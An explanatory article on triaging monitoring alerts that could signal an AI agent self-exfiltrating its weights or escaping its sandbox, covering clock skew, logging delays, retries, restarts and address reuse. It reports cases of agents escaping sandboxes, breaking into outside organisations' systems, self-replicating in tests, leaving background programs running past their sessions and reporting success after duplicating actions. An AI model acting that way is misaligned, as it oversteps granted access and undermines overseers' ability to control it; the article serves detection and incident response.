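# Telling system faults from AI self-exfiltration during incident triage

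## What self-exfiltration is and what triage has to decide

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files, opening web pages and sending requests to other programs. Companies that build these models run many agents for training, safety tests and their own programming work, and they monitor the machines involved. Sometimes the monitoring produces an alert that could mean an agent has got out of the environment its developer set up for it, or is copying itself elsewhere. The same alert could mean that a server retried a failed upload. Someone has to decide which, usually quickly and from incomplete records. Security teams use the word *triage* for this first sorting of an alert by likely cause, severity and required response.

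The most serious explanation for such an alert is self-exfiltration. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. An AI system self-exfiltrates when, without authorisation, it copies its weights, or causes something else to copy them, to a place its developer does not control. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but has little power over a copy on someone else's. Copies are easy to make and hard to find, so the developer may never recover them all.

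### What the definition leaves out

Several other events set off similar alerts but need different responses. The most common in the published incidents of 2025 and 2026 is the sandbox escape. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems and the internet, and an escape is when the agent reaches systems outside it. Escapes usually don't involve moving any weights. A large model runs on servers with specialised chips, while the agent's commands execute separately in the sandbox, so an agent that escapes may still have no access to its own weights.

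Unauthorised egress is broader than self-exfiltration. It is any network traffic that leaves a protected environment for a destination that nobody with authority approved for that traffic. An escaped agent can cause it, and so can a software updater that someone forgot to switch off.

Exfiltration can also be ordinary theft. MITRE's *Exfiltration*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines the term as an adversary trying to steal AI artefacts or information about the AI system. In the simplest case, the thief breaks in and takes the files, and the model does nothing. Theft and self-exfiltration can overlap when the thief uses the model. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes two routes to self-exfiltration: the model decides to copy its weights off the company network, or attackers trigger it to copy them to a location they control. Both fit the strict definition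 because the AI system does the copying.

An agent with permission to call a model service can also start another run of the same model without moving any weights. Developers build agents that do this to split up a long task. When agents do it without permission, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls the result a "rogue deployment", a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". This definition, from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, applies wherever the weights are. Anthropic's 2026 risk report for its model Claude Mythos Preview uses "self-exfiltration" only when weights go to an outside server. It separately defines a persistent rogue internal deployment as an unmonitored instance on Anthropic's own systems, either with its own chips or as a client with specially privileged access to the model service.

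Usage also varies on whether the weights a model copies must be "its own". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models had to break into vulnerable machines and install a working copy of a model there. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B copied itself in 6 to 19% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but the weights it installed were Qwen's. By the strict definition, the Claude runs were not self-exfiltration for that reason, and neither were the Qwen runs, because the researchers had authorised them. Both still show that the capability exists. Anthropic's risk report uses a looser definition, which includes a model copying out another model's weights. For the person on call, the difference hardly matters in the first hour, because weights being copied out are an emergency whichever model they belong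 to.

### The parts of an agent and the records they leave

The model only turns text into more text. A second program, the scaffolding, carries out the model's requests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes scaffolding as the code that structures the model's inputs and outputs and mediates its dealings with tools. The scaffolding sends the model the task and everything that has happened so far, and the model writes a request, such as a command to run. The scaffolding runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. Stopping the loop prevents the model from requesting anything new, but a program started by an earlier command may keep running.

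This loop produces the transcript, which records the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results of one run. It is the only record that may contain a stated reason for an action. It covers only what passed through the scaffolding, so it can miss much of what a program left running in the background does.

The other records are telemetry, data that machines and networks produce about their own activity. Host telemetry comes from the machine that runs the sandbox and records which programs started, which program started them, which files they opened, and whether any gained extra privileges. Network equipment produces flow records, which give the source, destination, time, duration and volume of each connection but usually not its content. Identity logs list which account or key gained access to which system, and when.

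How useful an identity log is depends on how the company hands out credentials, the passwords and keys that open its systems. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which its agents reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, describes one environment in unusual detail. Each run had its own container, an isolated space with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. Engineers controlled the network boundary separately from the container. The containers got packages from an internal server instead of the public internet, and many workloads used the same credential for that server. A log entry under a shared credential shows that some run used the server, but not which one. Shared services also make flow records harder to interpret, because when an internal server fetches something from outside at an agent's request, the connection appears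 under the server's address.

So investigators have to read the records together. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) distinguishes the logs kept by the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, from those kept by a tool's provider. The deployer's logs may be more useful for understanding how the tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and the provider's logs for understanding the effects of the tool itself. When one agent continues another's work, investigators may have to combine both agents' logs.

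None of these records includes the permission for the activity it logs. A flow record can include a connection to a storage site, but the approval for that site is in a configuration file, a ticket or a colleague's memory. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for system documentation and information about tools as well as activity logs. Little of this is visible from outside the company. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) rates unexpected external connections or replication as highly valuable for detecting AI systems outside human control, but gives them low feasibility for outside observers unless a regulator grants access. Many of the most telling records, such as model telemetry and internal service logs, are held inside the company, so triage falls mostly to the developer's own staff.

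### From alert to escalation

In an invented case, an engineer stops the overnight test run of a coding agent at 02:10. At 02:14, by the network monitor's clock, the machine that hosted the sandbox opens a connection to an address outside the company that is not on the approved list. The connection lasts nine seconds, and three megabytes go out. The monitor alerts the on-call responder.

The responder starts by classifying the incident, which means asking what happened and why, two questions that people easily confuse. The size of the transfer helps answer the first. A model the size of the larger Qwen model has 122 billion parameters, and at two bytes each its weights fill about 244 gigabytes, roughly eighty thousand times the three megabytes that left the machine. This connection did not carry the weights of a model that size. However, it might be one of many connections, and three megabytes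 is enough to hold passwords and keys. If the flow record is right, the responder can be certain only that there was egress to an unapproved address.

Containment means limiting the damage, and it often has to begin before classification is finished. It includes stopping leftover programs, cutting the machine's network access, revoking its credentials, and preserving its disk as evidence.

Escalation brings in people with more authority or different knowledge. For an incident involving an AI agent, that can mean alignment researchers as well as security staff, since a network specialist may not know what the model tends to do when it gets stuck. After the July incident, OpenAI wrote down a rule for alerts from the software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and if the paged teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the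 alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also deciding before another incident occurs who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outside parties and approve a restart.

### Five explanations for one connection

The responder's second question is why it happened, and the early records from that night fit all five possible answers. The transcript ends at 02:10 with an ordinary test command, and the connection used a service account that several programs on the machine share.

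The connection may have been caused by a fault, meaning a component not behaving as its designers intended. The stop command may have ended the agent's loop but left an upload program running, which retried after failing once. Or the monitor's clock may be five minutes fast, in which case the connection took place at 02:09, before the run was stopped.

In a misconfiguration, every component works as configured, but someone configured it wrongly. Suppose a firewall rule left open a route to the outside that the machine should not have had, and a routine program has been sending crash reports through it for weeks. The traffic would have triggered an alert that night only because the alert rule was new.

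Permitted work looks suspicious when the monitoring team doesn't know about it. For example, a colleague may have arranged for test results to go to an outside partner whenever a run ends, for any reason. In that case the engineer's stop caused the transfer, but everyone involved was authorized and the approved list is out of date.

An outside intruder with a stolen password could also have been using the machine for purposes unrelated to the agent, in which case the four-minute gap would be a coincidence.

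The last possible explanation is unauthorised action by the agent. In this scenario, the agent ran a command that started a program before the stop, and the program later sent data to a place the agent had no permission to reach. This explanation doesn't require a hidden motive. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that the most likely cause of a self-exfiltration attempt, if one occurred, would be an extreme workaround for an obstacle to finishing a task. The agent resembles a careless or disloyal employee more than a burglar because it is already inside and holds working credentials, so a valid login is weak evidence that it acted with permission. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists sandboxes against self-exfiltration among its measures against insider threats, alongside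 background checks on staff.

These explanations can hold at the same time. An intruder might plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and the agent's own tool call would then open the connection. A misconfiguration can also open a path that an agent then takes. In the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), test machines had internet access by mistake and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, though no model exfiltrated itself. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later alignment assessment, it kept the misconfiguration as a cause but added reckless conduct and biased reasoning by the models. Agents can also misuse access they were given deliberately. In the tests covered by *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute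 (AISI) had intentionally given agents open internet access, and they took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Ezell and colleagues base their framework on such chains of causes, in which design choices and outside conditions lead up to the agent's own error. So when a responder finds an open firewall rule, someone still has to find out what used it.

### Being right and being wrong about an alert

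An alert and the event it warns of can come apart in two directions. The standard terms for the outcomes are these:

| | The harmful event happened | The harmful event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True positive (but a false negative if responders dismiss it as harmless) | False positive |
| **No alert** | False negative | True negative |

The table can be used only after someone has specified which harmful event it covers. Suppose the 02:14 alert was labelled "possible self-exfiltration" and the agent had sent out a file of passwords. The alert is a false positive for self-exfiltration, because no weights moved, but a true positive for unauthorised egress. A responder who sees that three megabytes were sent, rules out the weights and closes the ticket as a false alarm is right about self-exfiltration but has turned the unauthorised egress into a false negative.

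Misconfiguration also fits the table awkwardly. If the crash-report program made the connection, no agent did anything wrong and "false positive" is the correct entry. But the firewall rule is still open, so the next agent to run on that machine will have a way out.

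## How clock errors and logging delays put events in the wrong order

In the invented case, one machine recorded that the engineer stopped the agent at 02:10, and another, the network monitor, recorded the connection at 02:14. To conclude that something acted four minutes after the stop, the responder has to assume that both clocks were right and that each timestamp marks when the event happened, not when it was logged. *SoK* (2020), a survey of artificial intelligence in digital forensics, points out that every reconstruction from timestamps depends on the first assumption, and that clock drift, manual clock changes and routine system processes can all make it false.

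### Why two machines disagree about the time

A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and no crystal vibrates at exactly its advertised rate. Najafi and Tai (2021) put the typical error at about 20 parts per million (ppm), or 1.7 seconds a day, and note that it often varies with temperature. Engineers who design time systems allow for larger errors, and *Graham* (Najafi and Wei, 2022) gives the usual maximum for an ordinary server as 200 ppm, or 17 seconds a day.

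Any two machines' clocks drift apart unless they are corrected. Most machines correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), repeatedly requesting the time from a better clock. When NTP works, it is far more accurate than triage needs. According to the current standard, *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010), typical machines on a fast local network are within a few hundred microseconds of the right time.

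Synchronisation can fail without anyone noticing. According to the documentation for NTPsec, one version of the NTP software, when a time server loses all its own sources, the machines below it go on accepting its time. They stop only when their calculated maximum error passes a threshold, by default 1.5 seconds. That error grows by 15 microseconds a second, so if the server starts out accurate, they can keep following it for more than a day. A machine that has lost contact with every time server gets no corrections. If its clock drifts by 50 ppm, it will be 90 seconds out after three weeks, though it will probably still do its normal work.

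Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) sampled the clocks of more than 8,000 public web servers for over six months and found only about 74% within ten seconds of the reference time. That study is old, and a company that trains AI models ought to do better than a random web server. But *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (Sharma, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports clock errors in a small AI cluster. The researchers set the cluster's clocks by hand before their experiments. The automatic synchronisation services then reintroduced errors, some above 600 milliseconds, and the researchers had to switch those services off.

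Many agent sandboxes are virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a host can freeze and later resume. A virtual machine's clock may stop while it is frozen. After a ten-minute pause, it can stamp events ten minutes early until the clock is corrected, and the correction then leaves a ten-minute gap in the log. A container normally uses its host's clock, so their timestamps agree. Smaller errors can occur when a machine starts, because the operating system first reads a small battery-powered clock that, according to notes from Rutgers University, often gains or loses seconds a day.

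Time-zone mistakes are larger but easier to recognise, because the error is usually a whole number of hours. If one machine logs in local time and another in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), an event can seem to happen several hours before its cause. Where clocks go back in autumn, local time also repeats an hour, so a timestamp of 01:30 may refer to either of two moments. The smallest of these errors come from leap seconds, which timekeepers occasionally add to UTC, most recently at the end of 2016. Some systems repeat a second and others spread the extra second over many hours, so two healthy machines can disagree by a fraction of a second for most of a day.

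### The time of an event and the time of its record

Even with perfect clocks, logging delays can put events in the wrong order. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors treat time, distinguishes event time, the time of an action according to the recording machine's clock, from observation time, when the record reaches the system that analyses it. A buffer, a queue or a broken network link can delay the record between the two.

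Logging delays can put events in the wrong order even when every clock is correct. Suppose a sandbox host sends its log entries to a central collector in batches every five minutes, while the network equipment sends its entries immediately. The agent starts an upload program at 12:00:05, the connection opens at 12:00:06, and the engineer stops the run at 12:00:30. The collector receives the connection record first, then the stop, and receives the record of the upload program starting only at 12:05:00. On a screen sorted by arrival time, the program appears to start four and a half minutes after the stop and almost five minutes after the connection it made.

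Sorting events by event time rather than arrival time corrects the misordering caused by logging delays, provided the original timestamps were kept. Some collectors keep only the arrival time, and some timestamps mean something other than what a reader expects. A flow record, for instance, may carry the time a connection closed. That hardly matters for a nine-second connection, but an hour-long upload will look as if it began an hour late. A duplicated request can also add an extra entry for a single action.

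Late records also weaken any conclusion based on missing records. If some hosts deliver their logs up to five minutes late, a responder who finds no earlier command that explains the connection at 12:03 has little evidence that none was issued, because the command may be in a batch that hasn't arrived. Heinzl and Nissl insist on distinguishing "no logon was recorded" from "no logon occurred". An investigator can infer the second from the first only with a known limit on lateness and some confidence that no records were lost.

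Security software seldom documents how clock errors and logging delays affect its conclusions. Heinzl and Nissl audited 38 papers on detectors that work from host telemetry. They found no stated limit on clock error in current detectors of this kind, and none of the papers specifies which of its conclusions would still hold if records were delayed, deleted or forged. Such a detector might still work well, but its user can't tell from the documentation whether "A, then B" in an alert would still be correct if the clocks were a minute apart.

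### A stop command and a fast gateway

A clock error is most misleading when it makes traffic that an agent sent before a stop command appear to come after it. Suppose an engineer's console, whose clock is right, stamps a stop command 12:00:30. The agent's traffic leaves through a gateway, the machine that connects the sandbox network to the outside, and the gateway's clock runs 90 seconds fast.

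| Event | Stamp in the log | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Connection leaves through the gateway | 12:01:20 | 11:59:50 |
| Engineer sends the stop command | 12:00:30 | 12:00:30 |

If the gateway's clock is 90 seconds ahead, a connection the agent opened 40 seconds before it was ordered to stop appears in the log 50 seconds after the order. If the clock is 90 seconds behind, a connection opened at 12:01:00 is stamped 11:59:30. When the stop order falls between those two times, activity that continued after the order looks like ordinary earlier work.

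To correct the stamps, the responder has to measure how far the two clocks differ, and NTP's own method does that. The console sends the gateway a message and notes the time, $T_1$. The gateway notes when the message arrives, $T_2$, and when its reply leaves, $T_3$. The console notes when the reply arrives, $T_4$. Mills and colleagues estimate the offset $\theta$ of the gateway's clock from the console's, and the round-trip delay $\delta$, as

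$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)]$$

$$\delta = (T_4 - T_1) - (T_3 - T_2)$$

The first difference, $T_2 - T_1$, is the true offset plus the travel time of the outgoing message. The second, $T_3 - T_4$, is the true offset minus the travel time of the reply. Averaging the two differences cancels the travel times if they are equal; otherwise, the estimate is wrong by half the difference between the travel times. Neither travel time can be negative and they add up to $\delta$, so the error cannot exceed $\delta/2$. IETF's *Network Time Protocol Version 5* (2024), a draft successor to the standard, uses the same half-delay as its estimate of the maximum error from unequal paths. The full error budget also allows for drift and the precision of the clocks.

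Say the responder tries this at 12:20. The message leaves the console at 12:20:00.000 and reaches the gateway at 12:21:30.030 by the gateway's clock. The reply leaves at 12:21:30.035 and arrives at 12:20:00.045 by the console's clock. The gateway is ahead by the average of 90.030 and 89.990 seconds, which is 90.010 seconds. The round trip took 0.040 seconds, excluding the 0.005 seconds at the gateway, so the estimate could be off by up to 0.020 seconds either way. Subtracting 90.010 seconds from 12:01:20 puts the connection at about 11:59:50, some 40 seconds before the stop.

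This removes the suggestion that the agent carried on after an order to stop. It leaves open whether anyone had approved the connection.

The measurement also becomes less reliable for older events, because clocks drift. It gives the offset at 12:20, but the responder needs the offset at 11:59:50. Over twenty minutes, a relative drift of 50 ppm adds only 0.06 seconds. Over a week, two clocks that are each 50 ppm out in opposite directions move 60 seconds apart, which is more than the 40-second margin in the example and could reverse the answer. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP* describes a hypothetical consultant who arrives a couple of months after a break-in and has to merge logs from firewalls, web servers and a database. By then, a single clock that is 50 ppm out would have drifted by more than four minutes. A second measurement an hour or two after the first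 gives the rate of drift, which lets the responder estimate the earlier offset. Someone should take both measurements before anyone corrects the gateway's clock, because the correction destroys the evidence of its offset and drift.

### Recovering the time from other records

If nobody measured the clock's offset while it was still possible, investigators can check the clock against events whose times they know independently. *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence* (Schatz, Mohay and Clark, 2006) treats this kind of matching as a research problem in its own right, because skew, drift, time zones and deliberate clock changes can all affect the same set of records.

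The largest published attempt to work out when AI agents acted comes from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They searched for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then spaced the actions between those moments evenly, counting each message as one step regardless of how long it took.

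Several of the report's graphs carry a note that timestamps "are reconstructed and may have some small error". In a test described in the appendix, the researchers hid known times one at a time and predicted each from its neighbours, in about 139,000 cases. The median error was about 12 seconds, the 90th percentile was about a minute, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes of the true time. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where the method had many nearby times to use. Where known times were sparse, or near the start or end of a transcript, the errors could be much larger, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off.

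Errors of that size don't matter for a graph of messages per hour, which is how the report mostly uses the times. But the estimated times would not settle the stop-command example. A tenth of them are wrong by more than a minute, so a 40-second gap between two reconstructed actions is weak evidence about which came first.

### When two events have no order

There is a simple rule for when clocks can decide. If one clock may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_A$ and the other by up to $\varepsilon_B$, the stamps prove an order only when

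$$|t_A - t_B| > \varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B$$

Heinzl and Nissl state this condition and include timestamp rounding in each bound. In the example, the uncorrected timestamps are 50 seconds apart, but the gateway's clock alone is off by 90 seconds, so they don't establish the order. After correction they are 40 seconds apart, and the remaining uncertainty is little more than a second even if both logs record only whole seconds. If the corrected connection time had been half a second before the stop, the right entry in the incident log would have been "order unknown".

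A clock error can reverse the logged order of two events if it is larger than the time between them. Sharma and colleagues ran a language model as one stage of a pipeline, with each stage on a separate machine, and shifted only that stage's timestamps. Shifts of up to 3 milliseconds caused no problems. At 5 milliseconds, the logs began to show messages being received before they were sent, although the pipeline still produced correct output at its normal speed. Messages took only a few milliseconds to travel between machines in the same rack, so a slightly larger clock error was enough to reverse their send and receive times. The 5-millisecond figure is specific to this setup, which used a small cluster and an artificial shift.

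Such impossible sequences prove that at least one clock is wrong, but their absence is weaker evidence that the clocks are right. In longer runs they sometimes became rarer, apparently because the clocks were drifting relative to each other. Some clock errors never produce an impossible sequence, and others produce one in only one direction of traffic. If the gateway's clock is fast, outgoing traffic looks slow, which is odd but possible. The error becomes clear only when the sandbox logs a reply more than a minute before the gateway logs it passing through.

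### Ordering by cause

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) describes a way to order events without clocks. It defines a relation "happened before", written $a \to b$, on the events of a system whose processes exchange messages. If $a$ and $b$ belong to the same process and $a$ comes first, then $a \to b$. If $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt, then $a \to b$. If $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, then $a \to c$. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, whatever their timestamps.

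The ordering is therefore only partial, and Lamport thought that many problems arise because people don't fully appreciate this. The relation $a \to b$ means that $a$ could have influenced $b$, not that it did. If $a$ and $b$ are concurrent, neither could have influenced the other.

The scaffolding may receive a stop command some seconds after the engineer sends it, and nothing on the agent's side can reflect the stop until then. Suppose the scaffolding's log has the agent's request on line 4,102 and the receipt of the stop on line 4,117. A single process writes the log's lines in order, so the request happened before the receipt and couldn't have been a response to the stop, even if the engineer pressed the button a second before the request. The responder can establish this without correcting any clocks. If the connection instead belongs to a program that started after line 4,117, the responder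 has a much more serious question to answer, because the scaffolding should have been running nothing new by then.

Lamport also showed how to number events to reflect this order. Each process keeps a counter and raises it between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. If one event happened before another, it always has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened first, because concurrent events get numbers too.

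Ordinary systems contain rougher versions of such counters, and forensic investigators use them. *The Reliability Of Clocks As Digital Evidence Under Low Voltage Conditions* (Sandvik, 2018) describes a Norwegian court case in which a phone's clock had gone back 24 hours at a time that mattered to the investigation. Record numbers in one of the phone's databases revealed the change because they kept rising while the clock went backwards. Someone investigating an agent can make the same check using a log's line numbers or a database's row numbers.

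Causal order can also fail, because it depends on recorded links between events. If a host doesn't log a program start, or neither machine keeps a record of a message between them, the events can look concurrent, and investigators have to rely on the clocks again.

### How often times match by chance

Sometimes investigators have only a suspicious connection and a list of agents that were running, without even a broken chain of records to link them. They can look for an agent that acted at the same moment, as Alibaba's researchers did when they matched firewall times to the runs of an agent in training. A close match is informative when only one agent was running, but it may be nearly useless when hundreds were.

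Suppose $N$ agents run at once, each makes network requests at random at an average rate $r$, and the responder accepts any request within a window of total length $w$ around the alert. The expected number of matches by pure chance is $Nrw$, and the probability of at least one is

$$P = 1 - e^{-Nrw}$$

Suppose there are 500 agents, slightly fewer than the 533 that Wijk and colleagues counted on the agents' message board as the attack on Hugging Face began. Each makes one network request every two hours, a very low rate for a coding agent, and the responder accepts matches within ten seconds either side, a window of 20 seconds. The expected number of innocent matches, $Nrw$, is then 500 × 20 / 7,200, or about 1.4, and the chance of at least one is 75%. If the clocks are only accurate to within 90 seconds either way, the window grows to 180 seconds and the responder should expect about a dozen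 innocent matches, so which agent they blame depends on where they start reading.

A match is better evidence when the responder already suspected the agent for some other reason, because by the same arithmetic that agent has only a 1 in 360 chance of matching the 20-second window by accident. A second alert that matches the same agent is also unlikely to be chance if the agents act independently, but often they don't. Engineers launch them in batches, scheduled jobs run on the hour, and a network fault can make hundreds of programs reconnect together. In the July incident, a large fraction of the agents in two batches with different start times stopped at the same point early on 12 July, and the investigators never found out why. An alert at that moment would have matched a great many agents that had just stopped.

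A message's content is a much better guide to its source than its timestamp. To identify who wrote what on the message board, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93. Three of the others appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the likely author's transcript ended. The last of these came from a background program that the likely author, also an agent, had started many hours earlier. The investigators thought this agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but they could not rule out that the agent had exited and its container had kept running.

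## How retries, reconnections and caches imitate an agent acting on its own

An agent had started the background program, which posted to the message board hours after the agent's transcript ended. Ordinary software does similar things without any agent. It retries failed requests, restarts stopped programs, contacts outside servers on a schedule and copies large files overnight. If an agent has recently run on the same machine, responders will naturally suspect the agent.

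### Repeated requests

Networks lose messages. When a program gets no reply to a request, it can't determine whether the request never arrived or the server carried it out and the acknowledgement was lost. Dropping the request might leave the work undone, so most software sends it again. If only the acknowledgement was lost, the server may perform the action twice.

*REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, compares three delivery guarantees. With at-most-once delivery, the client sends a request once, and it may fail. With at-least-once delivery, the client resends the request until it gets confirmation, so the action may happen more than once. Exactly-once delivery is harder, and the usual approach is to attach the same identifier, called an idempotency key, to a request and all its repeats. If the server has already handled that key, it returns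 the stored reply without repeating the action. Message queues need these keys too, because a queue can deliver the same message twice.

A retried upload can look like several uploads in a server's log, so a responder may infer that an agent kept trying to get data out after something blocked it. Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry. If a request passes through three programs and each makes up to three attempts, the last server can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one action. Repeats can also arrive late, because many programs double their waiting time after each failure. If the first wait is one second, the tenth retry comes 1,023 seconds (about 17 minutes) after the first attempt, which may be long after an engineer stopped the agent.

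Matching keys are the best evidence that the entries are repeats. Without keys, the responder can check whether the entries have the same contents and destination, and whether the time between entries matches the program's retry settings. A new destination or different contents would be hard to explain as a retry.

Different keys are weaker evidence of separate actions, because agents handle keys inconsistently. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through 25,930 test episodes in which simulated services, such as billing and email, failed in controlled ways. When every service accepted keys, the share of episodes with a duplicated action fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent either sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried.

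How a company builds its keys also affects whether a retry can be recognized as one. For agent workflows, AWS recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body, so that the same operation always gets the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds the time, rounded into intervals. A retry that falls into the next interval would then get a new key, making one action look like two.

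Li's results also show why a duplicate is weak evidence of an agent's intentions. Even an agent that checks whether an action went through before repeating it can cause one. A request that times out may never run, or it may still be in transit and run ten minutes later. Until it runs, every check gives the same result in both cases, so an agent that would resend a lost request will also resend a delayed one, and the action will then run twice. The strongest models duplicated only 0.5% of actions whose acknowledgement had gone missing, but they produced duplicates in 56% of episodes where the request was still in transit and 74% of episodes where the network delivered a request twice.

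The transcript may show no sign of this. In the double-delivery tests, the agent made one call and received one success message while the service acted twice. Across all the tests, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something. When a responder finds one call in the transcript and two actions in the service's log, the agent may have had no way of knowing about the second action, though the responder might suspect the agent of hiding it.

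A delayed request can also take effect after the agent has stopped. In some of Li's tests, the delay was between 40 seconds and two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. Li chose those delays for the simulation, so they don't show how long real services take. But any service that queues its work can carry out an agent's last request after a stop command, and the log entry will carry the agent's account name. If the service recorded when it received the request, that time shows whether the request came before the stop command.

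### One tool call in four log entries

Suppose an agent makes one tool call, to upload a three-megabyte test report to an internal storage server. The upload goes through a gateway that retries if it gets no reply within 30 seconds. The server saves the file, but its acknowledgement is lost. An engineer stops the agent at 02:10:00, and all the clocks are synchronized.

| Time | Machine | Log entry |
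|---|---|---|
| 02:09:40 | Sandbox host | Upload program sends 3 MB to the gateway, request 7f3a |
| 02:09:42 | Storage server | 3 MB received from the gateway and saved, request 7f3a |
| 02:10:12 | Storage server | 3 MB received from the gateway, already saved, request 7f3a |
| 02:10:13 | Gateway | 3 MB upload complete after two attempts, request 7f3a |

The gateway writes its entry only when a request finishes, so its single line comes last. A responder who searches for uploads around the time of the stop gets four results totalling 12 megabytes. Two come after the stop, on machines other than the agent's. If the search tool shows only the time, machine and size, the responder could reasonably fear that the agent had moved to other machines and was still sending data.

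The agent asked for one upload. The report left the sandbox once, but the gateway sent it to the storage server twice. The four entries share a request number, the transcript contains one matching call from before the stop, and the 30-second gap matches the gateway's retry setting. The responder can link the entries this way only because the gateway passed the number on, as AWS recommends. If it had given each attempt a new number, the responder would need the gateway's record of which attempts belonged to which request.

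### Agents that seem to survive a shutdown

An agent can appear in the logs to have come back after its shutdown, because stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel its job. Companies often run agents under a supervisor, a program that keeps a set number of jobs running and replaces any that exit. If an engineer kills the agent's process but leaves the job in place, the supervisor may start a replacement within seconds, with the same name, task and credentials. A queue with at-least-once delivery can have the same effect, because if a worker stops before confirming that it has finished a task, the queue gives the task to another worker, possibly on another machine.

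To tell whether the agent caused a restart, the responder has to find out what started the new process. Host telemetry usually identifies the parent program, and the supervisor's log should record the restart. The responder also needs to know when the restart settings last changed. If they are older than the run, the restart was routine. If a command in the transcript created the job or changed its settings, the agent caused the restart. The responder has to cancel the job in either case, because even a routine restart leaves an agent running that somebody meant to stop.

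A resumed session can also look like a stolen one. A program that loses its connection often reconnects with a saved session token, so the server logs activity from a new address with no new login. The session's identifier can't distinguish the two cases, because a thief would present the same one. The responder has to check whether the new address belonged to the original machine and whether that machine logged a dropped connection.

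Resuming a session can also change how an agent behaves. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a caching bug that affected its coding agent from 26 March to 10 April 2026. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of the bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept making tool calls with less and less record of why it had started, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

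Someone investigating a security alert could easily conclude from such a run that the agent had a hidden purpose. Comparing it with other resumed sessions on the same software version would help, because a bug like this should affect unrelated tasks too. But failing to reproduce a suspected fault is weak evidence against it. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the reported problems at first, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of this bug.

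### Traffic under the wrong name

Flow records identify machines by network address, and cloud systems reuse addresses. Suppose the agent's container exits at 02:10 and its address passes to a log-collection service at 02:12. If that service uploads data at 02:14 and the monitor's list of address holders is five minutes old, the monitor will attribute the upload to the agent.

Netflix described this problem in a 2025 account quoted by sysdesign-wiki, a site that summarises companies' engineering posts. Netflix had a system that matched network traffic to the programs responsible. When notice of a reassigned address arrived late, the system kept attributing traffic to the previous holder. About 40% of the services that Zuul, the gateway to Netflix's cloud services, appeared to communicate with were wrongly attributed to it. Holding records back for 15 minutes to let late notices arrive reduced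 the errors but did not eliminate them.

Netflix then switched to regular reports of what held each address and when. According to sysdesign-wiki, the next two-week test found no misattributed Zuul traffic. Misattribution is more common in services with many instances, such as Zuul, so the 40% figure is probably not typical. But a company that starts and stops hundreds of short-lived sandboxes also reuses addresses heavily.

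The responder therefore needs to know which system held the address at the moment of the connection, not which holds it now or held it when the monitor last updated its list. The sandbox host's records are a useful second check. If they are complete and contain no matching connection, something else probably made it.

### Regular contact with outside servers

Malicious software often contacts its controller at regular intervals, so security teams look for periodic outgoing traffic. *Malicious Overtones* (2019) describes a data-theft detector that used periodicity and the balance between outgoing and incoming bytes as signs of theft. Many harmless programs produce traffic with the same features. Update checkers contact their makers' servers every few hours, health checks confirm every few seconds that a service still responds, and programs that report performance data send much more than they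 receive.

The detector kept its false positive rate below 2% after training on days or weeks of traffic from individual machines, but a sandbox that exists for an hour has no such history. The regular connections began when the agent did, but this is weak evidence that the agent made them, because the update checker may also have started when the sandbox was switched on.

A regular interval between connections is poor evidence by itself, since harmless and malicious programs both run on timers. A better check is to start an identical sandbox without an agent and see whether the same connections appear. If they do, they probably come from the standard software. If they don't, the responder should find out which program opened them and who controls the destination.

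### What caches add and what they hide

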